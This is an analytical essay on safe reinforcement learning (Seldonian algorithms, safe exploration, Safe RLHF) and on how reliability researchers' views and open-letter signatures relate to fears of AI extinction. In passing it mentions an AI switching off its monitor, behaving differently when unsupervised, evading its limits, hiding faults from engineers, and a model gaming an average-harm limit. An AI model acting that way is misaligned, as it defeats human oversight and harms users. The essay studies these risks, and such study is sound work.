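The chance that a Seldonian algorithm returns an unacceptable solution is at most δ. If it can't find a solution that meets this standard, it reports "No Solution Found". Thomas named these algorithms after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, and published the framework in *Science* with five colleagues in 2019.

A simple Seldonian algorithm uses part of its data to choose a promising candidate and the rest to test it. Suppose the user of the delivery robot will accept a collision on at most 10 per cent of trips. Then *g* is the share of trips with a collision, minus 0.10. If the candidate policy has a collision on 50 of 1,000 test trips, the estimate of *g* is −0.05. This looks safe, but the robot may have been lucky. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin to add to the estimate:

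margin = range × √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

Each trip scores either −0.10 or 0.90, a range of 1. With δ at 5 per cent and *n* at 1,000 trips, the margin is 0.039, so the cautious estimate of *g* is −0.011 and the policy passes. With 10 collisions in 200 trips, the estimate is still −0.05, but the margin is 0.087. The cautious estimate rises to 0.037, so the algorithm rejects the policy, although it may be safe. At this collision rate, the policy would need 600 trips to pass.

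Raising confidence by cutting the permitted chance of failure from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent increases the requirement only from 600 trips to about 1,400. Ruling out rare harms takes many more trips. If the user will accept a collision on only one trip in 10,000, the robot needs about 150 million collision-free trips to pass the Hoeffding test. An exact calculation for yes-or-no events reduces this to about 30,000. Nobody can collect a sample of human extinctions, so a test like this could apply only to warning signs, such as attempts by an AI system to switch off its monitor.

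The guarantee also assumes that the test trips resemble later ones and that the user accepts the result. If a company tests 20 unsafe policies on separate data, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

### Grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues first tried the method on records of 43,303 university students, predicting their average grades in the first three semesters from nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap between the average errors was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website Thomas runs. The researchers limited the gap to 0.05 points and allowed a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it. Both versions of their Seldonian algorithm stayed within the limit and always returned a solution.

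There are many definitions of fairness, and some cannot hold at the same time. In a second test, the researchers predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0 and let the user enter a definition of fairness as an equation. They tried five definitions, and each competing algorithm, including two designed for fairness, produced very unfair results under at least one. The Seldonian algorithm did not require the user's definition in advance.

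The insulin experiment was closer to the usual concerns of safe reinforcement learning. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and too much can make their blood sugar dangerously low. Thomas and colleagues used a detailed simulation of a patient's metabolism to adjust the dose. They required that a new treatment policy not make low blood sugar more common than it was under the existing policy. A standard algorithm often broke this rule, even though its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. When it found none, the patient kept the existing policy.

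By the same calculation as in the robot example, 200 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent. The patients were also simulated, and *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* (Stanford News) reported that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people. Still, the experiment convincingly shows that a penalty in the reward is a poor substitute for a limit.

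A Seldonian algorithm protects only against harms that somebody has thought of. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged that their framework did not give machines human values or prevent "undesirable behaviors that the user never considered", and they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the second problem.

### What "safe exploration" meant in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had in turn drawn on the academic literature, including earlier work by Thomas. It called safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems and referred readers to García and Fernández for a full review. Its own discussion mostly describes existing methods, such as planning for bad outcomes, learning from demonstrations, practising in simulation, and staying in areas where the system can recover from any mistake.

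They meant the same thing by the term as the academics did. Their main example was an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. They also reused the academics' example of a robot helicopter. They defined the problem as preventing exploratory actions whose harm outweighs the long-term value of exploring. This definition compares harm with benefit. The constrained problem instead sets a fixed limit on harm, but the academic literature already contained both approaches.

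Amodei and colleagues differed from the academics mainly in how they expected the problem to develop. An engineer can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, because it can fail in only a few ways, all known in advance. Amodei and colleagues thought this approach would stop working as AI systems gained autonomy and took on jobs like running a power grid, where nobody could list every possible failure. They also warned that a program that explores systematically might do more harm than one that acts at random, because it can carry through a bad plan. In 2016 many of the methods in the literature had not yet been tried with deep neural networks, and they wanted researchers to try them.

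None of this requires believing that AI might cause human extinction. Amodei and colleagues mentioned the debate about superintelligence but said that extreme scenarios could make discussions of accidents needlessly speculative. They preferred problems that were worth solving whichever risks turned out to matter. They also classed safe exploration, the problem with the longest academic history, among those that arise even when the designer has chosen the right objective. It therefore left out the central long-term worry, that a capable machine might have the wrong goal.

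A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of small test environments from DeepMind. They covered safe exploration, an established academic problem, alongside several problems from the long-term tradition: whether people can safely interrupt a program, whether it behaves differently when its supervisor is absent, and whether it copes with changes to itself. But academic researchers kept their own reasons for the work. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues) still gave self-driving cars and robots as the uses that made safety urgent.

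### The same constraint in language models

In 2023 Yaodong Yang, who also worked on that review, and colleagues at Peking University extended the constrained problem to language models with a training method called Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback). People compared pairs of answers from a language model, judging separately which was more helpful and which was less harmful. The researchers used these judgements to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. As in the robot example, the training procedure adjusted the penalty for harm automatically.

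A language model could also meet a limit on average harm by giving harmless answers to nearly everyone and detailed instructions for making a weapon to a few. A Seldonian test could instead put an upper limit on how often harmful answers occur, but only for requests like those in the test. People trying to misuse a model deliberately choose unusual requests, which the limit would not cover.

### Michael Littman's objections

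Littman (2015) published *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)* on 28 January, after newspapers had reported FLI's open letter as an "ominous warning". He retold Bostrom's argument as a story in three acts: computers and software steadily improve, an intelligence explosion occurs, and a superintelligence defeats humanity. He agreed that the first was happening but objected to the second, which he said "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science and natural intelligence".

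He pointed out that faster computers need factories as well as clever designs, that the cost of those factories was rising exponentially, and that quantum physics limits how fast a transistor can work. He added that most of the problems people associate with human intelligence are NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard, like the problems in Dietterich's essay. His example, factoring large numbers, was a mistake, because nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete and most specialists doubt that it is, but his argument doesn't depend on the example.

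Littman then explained that people solve such problems because "we cheat". They build a simplified model of the part of the world that interests them and accept some loss of accuracy. He thought no computer could simulate reality accurately faster than reality unfolds. But a machine could also use simplified models, and to outmanoeuvre people it would need only better or faster models than theirs. His account of human thinking therefore weakens his case against superhuman machines, but not his points about factories and physics.

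He had made some of the same claims in an interview on LessWrong, *qa with michael littman on risks from ai*, when he was at Rutgers University, before he moved to Brown in 2012 (Brown Alumni Magazine, 2025). He gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, a 50 per cent chance by 2062 and a 90 per cent chance by 2112. The 2050 date was partly a joke, and he got it by extending a line on a graph of progress on one NP-complete problem. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction at "epsilon", a mathematician's term for a quantity close to zero. If society collapsed, he said, it would be because people were being stupid. He also thought it impossible to prove a machine friendly, since people can't prove that about one another.

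Littman therefore expected very capable AI but rejected the claim that it would escape human control with catastrophic results. His main reason was that intelligence grows by experimenting with the world and cannot be "turbocharged by introspection". One reader replied that a dangerous machine would not need a humanlike mind and "just has to be good at physics and engineering". The reader believed a program with enough computing power could work out much of physics from very few observations. The reader and Littman disagreed mainly about how much real-world experience a machine needs before it becomes dangerous.

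After *Concrete Problems* appeared, Jeff Kaufman interviewed Littman for a project assessing the risk from superintelligence. Kaufman reports in *Conversation with Michael Littman* that Littman still expected human-level AI eventually but thought it was many conceptual breakthroughs away. He believed nobody could usefully work on the risks of superintelligence until more of those breakthroughs had happened. He had only skimmed *Concrete Problems*, but he considered the problem of telling machines what people care about "a great research problem" and was working on it himself. He valued that research for its present uses and did not think it would help with long-term safety. In an email he added that it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity, a point similar to Dietterich's joke about "Smartonium".

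Kaufman also asked what Littman would recommend if deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, the techniques of the time, turned out to be enough for human-level AI. Littman found the question hard to take seriously. He guessed that loss of control would still not be among his most urgent concerns, but he was very unsure. The question is less hypothetical now that systems built largely from those two techniques can complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. These systems may still fall short of general human ability, but researchers can already use them to study how an AI system evades its limits. This greatly weakens Littman's argument that such work has to wait.

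In October 2026 he was still stressing the importance of experience. Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, quotes him saying that reinforcement learning "still doesn't feel solved to me". He said it was exhausting how much data current systems need, and that they don't make the creative leaps animals do. He doubted that a warehouse full of robots could gather enough experience to prepare a robot for an ordinary house, because it would be too slow and there are too many special cases.

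Littman made an exception for mathematics, where a program can write a proof, check it and learn from the result, and he said this had been "quite effective". The exception matters for his older argument because many experiments in AI research also need only a computer. By his reasoning, he should expect fast progress in AI research even while household robots remain clumsy.

### Philip Thomas and the extinction statement

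Little in Thomas's earlier writing suggests that he would sign a statement about extinction. On the UMass Amherst site, he wrote that keeping intelligent machines well behaved is a pressing problem, not one for "science fiction movies or the distant future." He called the site "AI Safety" and devoted it to biased predictions and insulin doses. He notes there that his co-authors may not share his views.

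Thomas used science fiction as a contrast, as Littman and Dietterich did, but he made a weaker claim. Littman said the catastrophe would not happen, while Thomas said AI systems were already causing harm, which leaves open whether they might cause far greater harm later. The 2017 paper describes the potential of machine learning to cause harm, "including catastrophic harm", as a pressing concern, and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The citation is brief and Thomas wrote the paper with three other people, so it does not establish what he thought about extinction.

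The extinction statement does not give its signatories' reasons, and Thomas does not appear to have published his. The rapid progress of language models may have changed his mind, or he may equally have worried about extinction for years and seen no reason to mention it in papers about grades and insulin.

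## Who signed the public letters, and what a signature shows

Like Philip Thomas, most researchers in the earlier cases who signed a letter do not appear to have published their reasons, so the best place to start is the wording they signed. A person could sign FLI's 2015 letter without holding any unusual opinion about AI, but the 2023 statement, taken literally, required signers to accept that AI might cause human extinction.

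### What the signers agreed to

Signers of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2015, recommended more research on keeping increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial". In March 2023, signers of FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In April, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI published a letter offering "a balanced perspective" on managing progress in AI. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

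Signers of the pause letter went furthest in accepting that very capable AI is coming. They agreed that current systems were already "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Signers of the 2015 letter agreed only that research was "progressing steadily" and that its effects on society would probably grow. The AAAI leaders expected AI to be "increasingly game-changing" in fields such as healthcare and education, as did many people with no interest in superintelligence. The extinction statement gives no date and doesn't describe the dangerous system, so someone who thinks the danger is 50 years away could sign it.

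One short clause in the 2015 letter concerns control: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A car that mistakes a mattress for a road sign violates this as plainly as the paperclip machine does. In the pause letter, signers complained that laboratories were building "digital minds" that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and asked "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" A person can answer no while thinking the risk is small, though it would be odd to sign while thinking there was none. The AAAI leaders wrote about errors, bias, privacy, malicious users and jobs, but did not mention machines escaping control. The extinction statement does not specify how extinction would happen. A signer might be thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, in which case the machine would be doing what its users wanted.

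None of the four texts ranks the danger from superintelligence above nearer harms. The pause letter lists propaganda and lost jobs before "nonhuman minds", and a footnote on the risks cites both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper by Emily Bender and others on the present harms of language models. The signers wanted AI research refocused on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust, a goal close to that of reliability research. The AAAI leaders mentioned "longer-term effects" once, in the same phrase as short-term ones.

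The extinction statement comes closest to the priority premise, but it compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with fraud or biased software. It also doesn't require a high estimate of the risk. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it sincerely, because that chance of 8 billion deaths amounts to 8 million expected deaths, slightly more than countries have officially reported from COVID-19.

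The 2015 letter asked for so little that Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky both signed it.

### Signatures from the earlier cases

The table also covers two later texts, an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and a November 2026 statement against Anthropic.

| Person | Part in the earlier cases | Texts signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bart Selman | Co-chaired the 2008–09 AAAI panel | 2015 letter, pause letter, AAAI letter, extinction statement |
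| Eric Horvitz | Convened the panel; wrote with Dietterich | 2015 letter, AAAI letter, extinction statement |
| Tom Dietterich | Studied unfamiliar inputs; FLI grant | 2015 letter, AAAI letter, statement against Anthropic |
| David McAllester | Chaired the panel's group on control | Extinction statement |
| Manuela Veloso | FLI grant | AAAI letter |
| Daniel Weld | FLI grant | 2015 letter |
| Brian Ziebart | FLI grant | Extinction statement |
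| André Platzer | Formal verification; FLI grant | Extinction statement |
| Joseph Sifakis | Formal verification | Extinction statement |
| Philip Thomas | Safe reinforcement learning | Extinction statement |
| Prasad Tadepalli | Dietterich's colleague at Oregon State | Extinction statement |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Organised the Reliable Machine Learning workshops | 2015 letter, extinction statement |
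| Dan Hendrycks | Wrote with Dietterich; directs the Center for AI Safety | Extinction statement |
| Stuart Russell | Long-term AI safety | 2015 letter, pause letter, extinction statement, superintelligence statement |
| Max Tegmark | Long-term AI safety; co-founded FLI | 2015 letter, pause letter, extinction statement, statement against Anthropic |

These lists may be incomplete, so a text missing from someone's row does not mean that the person refused to sign it. The PDF of the pause letter prints only "a sample of the most prominent signatories", and the Center for AI Safety shows its list in stages, with a "Show More" button. Confirming that a researcher did not sign requires searching the complete lists.

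The listed names are probably genuine. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016) describes email checks, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. These checks don't show what people meant by signing.

In 2009 Horvitz and Selman reported their panel's scepticism about large-scale loss of control. In 2023 both signed the extinction statement, as did two other panel members, McAllester and Sheila McIlraith. They may have changed their minds as AI improved. But the panel had spoken of a "low likelihood" of radical outcomes, and a person can consistently think extinction unlikely and want governments to work on preventing it.

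The grant recipients show more clearly that a researcher's silence about extinction is poor evidence of what they will later be willing to say about it. None of the eight reliability researchers FLI funded in 2015 mentioned superhuman AI, loss of control or extinction in their public summaries, yet at least two, Platzer and Ziebart, signed in 2023.

Selman signed the pause letter and the AAAI letter within weeks of each other. The two positions are compatible, because the pause letter covered only models larger than GPT-4 and explicitly excluded "AI development in general". University scientists could have spent the six months studying existing models. Depending on which letter they saw, people who knew of only one might take him for an alarmed critic of the whole industry or a moderate who wanted governments to fund more research on large models.

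The AAAI leaders were not an opposing camp either. At least seven of the 19 had been among the prominent signers of the 2015 letter, and at least three (Selman, Horvitz and the former AAAI president Alan Mackworth) signed the extinction statement soon afterwards.

Signing one text did not commit a person to another. Zac Hatfield-Dodds signed the extinction statement but declined to co-author the paper on guaranteed safe AI, so he was evidently willing to endorse the concern about extinction without endorsing the paper's remedy.

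### The reasons signers gave

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students used interviews and questionnaires to ask 37 signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They approached the signers as experts and were particularly interested in those without a large public platform, whose opinions the press had mostly missed.

Most of the signatories interviewed agreed with the spirit of the letter, but many did not expect or even want a pause, and existential risk was not their main concern. Some hoped to give cautious developers a reason to slow down. Others wanted to push regulators to act faster, or to correct a public debate that treated AI as either a doomsday machine or the answer to every problem. They worried about convincing falsehoods, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. All of them thought the pace of development and deployment was inappropriate and potentially very dangerous,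 and they traced the danger to companies releasing barely tested systems that nobody understood. Reliability researchers had made the same complaint about other software for decades.

These interviews cannot show how common such views were. FLI had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, so the students heard from roughly one signer in 750, and those who agreed to talk may have differed from the rest. The students had also set out to learn about concerns beyond existential threats, which probably encouraged people to raise them. Still, the interviews do show that not everyone signed out of fear of extinction.

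Two professors at the University of California, Irvine, gave their reasons publicly. Murray (2023) reports that Pierre Baldi signed on the first day. He doubted that anyone could enforce a pause worldwide but thought the letter would still help raise awareness. His colleague Padhraic Smyth complained that language models "don't know what they don't know" and confidently produce plausible text that is completely wrong. That problem is very close to the one behind Dietterich's work on competence modelling. Smyth wanted testing and certification like those that car makers and drug companies face.

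Baldi and Smyth both later signed the extinction statement. Smyth may have worried about extinction all along and chosen the reliability argument for an article aimed at the public, or he may have seen extinction as one of several results of deploying systems nobody understands. Either way, a reader could not have predicted from his stated reason for signing the first text that he would sign the second.

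A third Irvine professor, Sameer Singh, refused to sign the pause letter although he shared much of Smyth's concern. He had spent five or six years working out how to interpret language models, and he thought their rapid spread could lead to "catastrophic consequences". He objected that the letter included too little about concrete dangers and practical plans. He saw the real danger as models intelligent enough for people to deploy in critical applications but less reliable than they seemed. Smyth signed the letter, although his views on reliability are hard to distinguish from Singh's.

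Other people may have stayed off the lists because they were reluctant to be associated with the subject. David Krueger, who helped push for the extinction statement, said people used to mock him for worrying about existential risk.

KTVZ, an Oregon television station, published his explanation that scientists hesitate to speak out partly because they don't want to seem to suggest AI "consciousness or AI doing something magic". Someone with that worry could agree with the whole statement and still not speak out.

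### Bruce Schneier's second thoughts

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement, but two days after its release he wrote on his blog, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as a comparison, and he thought AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear weapons as a risk to take seriously but not panic over. He considered it "a really low bar" to ask for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction".

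Schneier's reading is careless but not absurd. Few people think of an ordinary pandemic as a threat to the whole species, so a reader who starts from the comparison can take "extinction" for emphasis, though someone reading the sentence from the beginning will take it literally. Schneier also agreed with three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who guessed, without surveying the signers, that most of them believed runaway AI was still some way off and would require a significant scientific advance.

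Schneier ended by resolving not to sign group statements. The Center for AI Safety still listed him as a signer in October 2024, so anyone counting names would count him as an expert worried about extinction, though he had publicly denied this more than a year earlier. He is only one signer, and Thomas and Platzer may not have read the sentence as he did. But few signers have explained themselves at such length, and nobody knows how many others would add a similar correction.

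### What organisers and reporters added

Headlines saying that experts were warning of extinction surprised Schneier. The Center for AI Safety had encouraged this reading. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the signers as a coalition "establishing the risk of extinction" from future AI as "one of the world's most important problems". The signers had called it a global priority, which is a weaker claim, and a list of names cannot establish how large a risk is. On the statement's own page, the Center said more modestly that it wanted to show that a growing number of experts took some of the most severe risks seriously.

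Reporters had read much more into the 2015 letter. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* described the letter as addressing concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". Those concerns did motivate FLI, but the letter doesn't mention them. Readers of the article would have wrongly thought that Dietterich had given this warning.

The website of *AI Magazine*, AAAI's journal, cites *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as a letter by ten authors, with Dietterich second. The same ten people head the printed list of signers, which the editor arranged in order of signing. The citation therefore seems to list early signers as if they were authors, and it is not evidence that Dietterich wrote any of the text.

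In *Research Priorities*, the longer document attached to the letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark credit him, Horvitz and Selman, among many others, with "valuable feedback" on their draft. He therefore probably knew what the research programme contained when he signed, but the credit does not show that he agreed with all of it or that his comments were favourable.

The number of signatures is even easier to misread. On 11 January 2015 CSER counted just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers who had signed the letter. By the end of the year, when *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* appeared in print, nearly 7,000 people had signed, including filmmakers, health-care workers and philosophers. The larger number is evidence that the letter was popular, but it is weaker evidence of expert opinion than the first 70 or so names.

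### Superintelligence in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026

In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and there was "strong public buy-in". A signer has to accept that superintelligence is plausible enough to be worth prohibiting and that nobody yet knows how to build it safely. The statement gives no date, so a person who thought superintelligence was a century away could sign without giving up much.

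Even the statement's supporters described it in different ways. The Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium in its newsletter. Russell, who signed, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. His interpretation is defensible because the statement includes conditions for lifting the prohibition. But someone who favoured safety requirements and disliked bans would need Russell's comment as well as the statement to feel comfortable signing.

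Critics such as the policy writer Dean Ball objected that the statement did not explain how a moratorium would work. Scott Alexander defended it, arguing that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The missing explanation also makes the signatures harder to interpret, since two signers might want incompatible laws.

The Future of Life Institute named Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao alongside Russell when it summarised the first 65,000 or so signatures. It had counted 134,015 by June 2026. Russell, Bengio and Hinton had already explained at length why they feared losing control of AI, so their signatures tell us little new about their views.

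Dietterich's signature on *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026 is more surprising. The statement accuses Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, of exploiting an undeserved reputation for safety. It begins "Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control", then complains that the company is racing to build such AI first.

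The warning about an intelligence explosion in that sentence is Anthropic's, so Dietterich's signature doesn't show that he endorsed it. The signers accuse the company of acting against its own stated beliefs, which they can do without sharing those beliefs. They also say in their own voice that Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for self-serving regulation and made a "reckless attempt to amass power", but someone who thought recursive self-improvement would soon stall could accept all of these claims.

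The list of signers supports the narrower reading. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that it ranges from Nobel and Turing prize winners to Guillaume Verdon, who promotes a movement for faster AI development under the name "Beff Jezos". Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also signed. People who disagree so completely about superintelligence can hardly have signed because of a shared view of it.

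The statement calls the pursuit of power "reckless", but two of the organisations that backed it applied the word to work on recursive self-improvement instead. The Future of Life Institute's headline was *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) refers to a "reckless attempt to build recursively self-improving AI". Anyone who learned of Dietterich's signature from either page could easily conclude that he had adopted the long-term view.

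A simpler explanation is that he signed because of opinions he already held. The complaint about self-serving regulation is much like the one he made about AI companies in 2023, and his 2015 essay on the intelligence explosion gave him grounds to object to a company that seemed eager to hand over autonomy to machines. But the signature is also consistent with a new fear of losing control, and it doesn't show which of these reasons moved him.

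### How far a name should change an estimate

A signature is useful evidence of a belief only if people who hold the belief are more likely to sign than people who don't. Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI researchers think extinction is a serious possibility, and an organiser invites all 1,000 to sign a statement about it. If 60 per cent of those 300 sign and 15 per cent of the other 700 do, the list will have 180 signers who hold the belief and 105 who don't. Knowing only that a researcher signed would then raise the probability that they hold the belief from 30 to 63 per cent.

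If the text were instead as easy to agree with as the 2015 letter, and 55 per cent of the unworried researchers signed it, the list would have 180 worried names and 385 others. A signature would then raise the chance that a researcher is worried to only 32 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Dietterich's signature in 2015 is almost no evidence of whether he feared extinction, while Platzer's in 2023 is much more informative on that question.

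The meaning of a missing name also depends on whether the person was invited to sign. In the first example, where everyone was invited, 120 of the 715 people who didn't sign are worried, or 17 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of the whole group. If the organiser had invited only 200 of the 1,000, chosen without regard to their opinions, 57 would have signed and 264 of the remaining 943 would be worried, or 28 per cent. A missing name would then be almost no evidence of a person's views, although a signature would be as strong evidence as before. A missing name is somewhat more informative when organisers mostly approach likely supporters, but outsiders rarely know whom they approached.

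A person's own explanation can be better evidence than a signature or its absence. Singh's reasons for not signing the pause letter are more informative than the fact that he didn't sign, and Schneier's blog post means that his signature can't be read in the usual way. In July 2023 Dietterich compared both FLI's pause letter and the extinction statement to fundraising letters, so his opinion of them at that time is known whether or not his name is on the full lists. Judging by their 2023 signatures, Platzer, Ziebart and Tadepalli probably thought that AI posed some risk of extinction and that governments should work to reduce it. Only their own words could show that they expected an intelligence explosion, or that they thought the danger mattered more than a car that fails to brake on ice.

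## What the cases share, where they differ, and what explains it

Some researchers may look more sceptical than others only because someone asked for their views. Tom Dietterich's views are on record in twelve years of interviews, essays and signatures, whereas the only known evidence of André Platzer's opinion on human extinction is his signature on a one-sentence statement.

The researchers were most alike in the problems they studied. Detecting unfamiliar inputs, limiting harm during learning and proving controllers safe also interested people who feared superintelligence. Methods passed mainly from reliability research to long-term safety. Amodei and colleagues took safe exploration from the academic literature in 2016, and Dalrymple's group built on existing verification research in 2024. Fewer ideas passed the other way, and Dietterich's detection guarantee, Platzer's braking proofs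 and Philip Thomas's Seldonian algorithms do not cover machines that hide their faults from their engineers.

Institutional ties varied more. Dietterich, Platzer and Brian Ziebart took FLI grants, while Gerwin Klein only gave an interview to MIRI. The researchers differed most in what they said about the three premises.

| Person | Is very capable AI coming? | Could it escape control with catastrophic results? | Does this deserve priority over nearer harms? |
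|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Dietterich | Possibly, but nobody should take it for granted (2024) | He could not rule it out, but thought people could limit a system's resources (2015) | No, he called the talk "a distraction" (2023) |
| Michael Littman | Yes, eventually | No, he put the chance of extinction near zero | Probably not |
| Joseph Sifakis | He doubts that machine learning will get there (2023) | He signed the extinction statement (2023) | No statement found |
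| Gerwin Klein | He thought self-reasoning programs were still near science fiction (2014) | He thought nobody could verify a truly unpredictable system (2014) | No statement found |
| Platzer, Ziebart and Thomas | No statement found | They signed the extinction statement (2023) | No statement found |

Littman, Dietterich and Sifakis disagreed with different claims, so persuading all three would take three different arguments. Littman rejected the claim about control, Dietterich objected mainly to the claim about priority, and Sifakis doubts the claim about arrival but signed the statement anyway.

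The usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", hide these differences. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, pointed out that people sometimes apply the labels to the abilities of AI systems and sometimes to their effects on society. In October 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz gave the example of a not very intelligent system with access to major weapons, which fits neither label because it combines modest abilities with extreme harm.

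### How typical were they?

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed experts about superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), AAAI sent his anonymous survey in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with a long record of important work. Etzioni asked only one question, which was when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

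Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose "in more than 25 years", and 25 per cent chose "never".

Etzioni published the results that September in an *MIT Technology Review* article arguing that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

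In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked his survey respondents about a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years". Three-quarters of the respondents expected superintelligence at some point, so the data could have supported the opposite headline. Dafoe and Russell also argued that a distant date is no reason to dismiss a risk, and gave climate change as a comparison. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough.

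Dafoe and Russell were right that the date and the danger are separate questions, but the date does affect priority. If a problem is a century away and later researchers will understand it much better, waiting may be sensible, which was roughly Littman's position. To answer him, they needed to show that the work would take a long time. They argued briefly that in 1960 Norbert Wiener had stated the problem of giving machines the right objectives, and nobody had solved it since.

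They could also have used a survey figure more carefully. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. That probability combines "on balance bad" with "existential catastrophe", so it doesn't show how many feared extinction.

Etzioni answered in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. His own data were thin because 113 of the 193 fellows did not reply, so the share of all fellows who would have said "never" could be anywhere from 10 to 69 per cent.

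AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys. For its October 2023 survey, it recruited from six conferences and journals, up from two the year before. Dietterich criticised that survey's 5 per cent figure for extinction or a similar catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She had received an invitation but ignored it, as she usually does with requests from strangers.

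A middle figure like 5 per cent also hides how far apart experts are. The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe and Yann LeCun's of effectively zero. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected slower progress towards superintelligence than company leaders had promised.

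Littman's near-zero estimate was well below the median answer in the 2023 survey, though others shared it. Dietterich is harder to place because the views he published in 2015 fit either of the two most common answers to Etzioni's survey. None of these surveys reports reliability researchers separately, so it is unknown whether they were more sceptical than their colleagues.

### Four explanations

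Reliability researchers and people worried about extinction may have agreed on what to do without agreeing on why. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommended this approach for AI policy and called it an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. It suits cases where people must act before they can settle their disagreement. One of the paper's examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

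Two ideas from the study of science show how such cooperation works. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how amateur collectors, trappers and zoologists built up a natural history museum in Berkeley. These groups had different aims, but all of them could use the same labelled specimens, which Star and Griesemer called boundary objects. The historian Peter Galison described "trading zones", where physicists who built instruments and those who wrote theories developed enough common language to exchange results, even when they disagreed about what the results meant.

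An engineer can use Hendrycks and Dietterich's image benchmark to compare cameras for cars, and someone worried about extinction can use it to measure progress on safety. Burden and colleagues think benchmarks from the long-term side are also useful for self-driving cars and other robots. One example is SafeLife, which tests whether a program causes side effects in a simple simulated world. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger welcomed such overlap as a source of collaboration.

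If this explanation is right, joint documents should be specific about tasks and vague about reasons, and cooperation should become difficult when the tasks diverge. FLI's 2015 letter and the call for papers for the New York workshop fit the first prediction. The second has some support, since Dietterich wanted to give AI systems much broader knowledge, while Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety research that did not increase general ability. But agreement on tasks does not explain why several reliability researchers later signed a statement about extinction.

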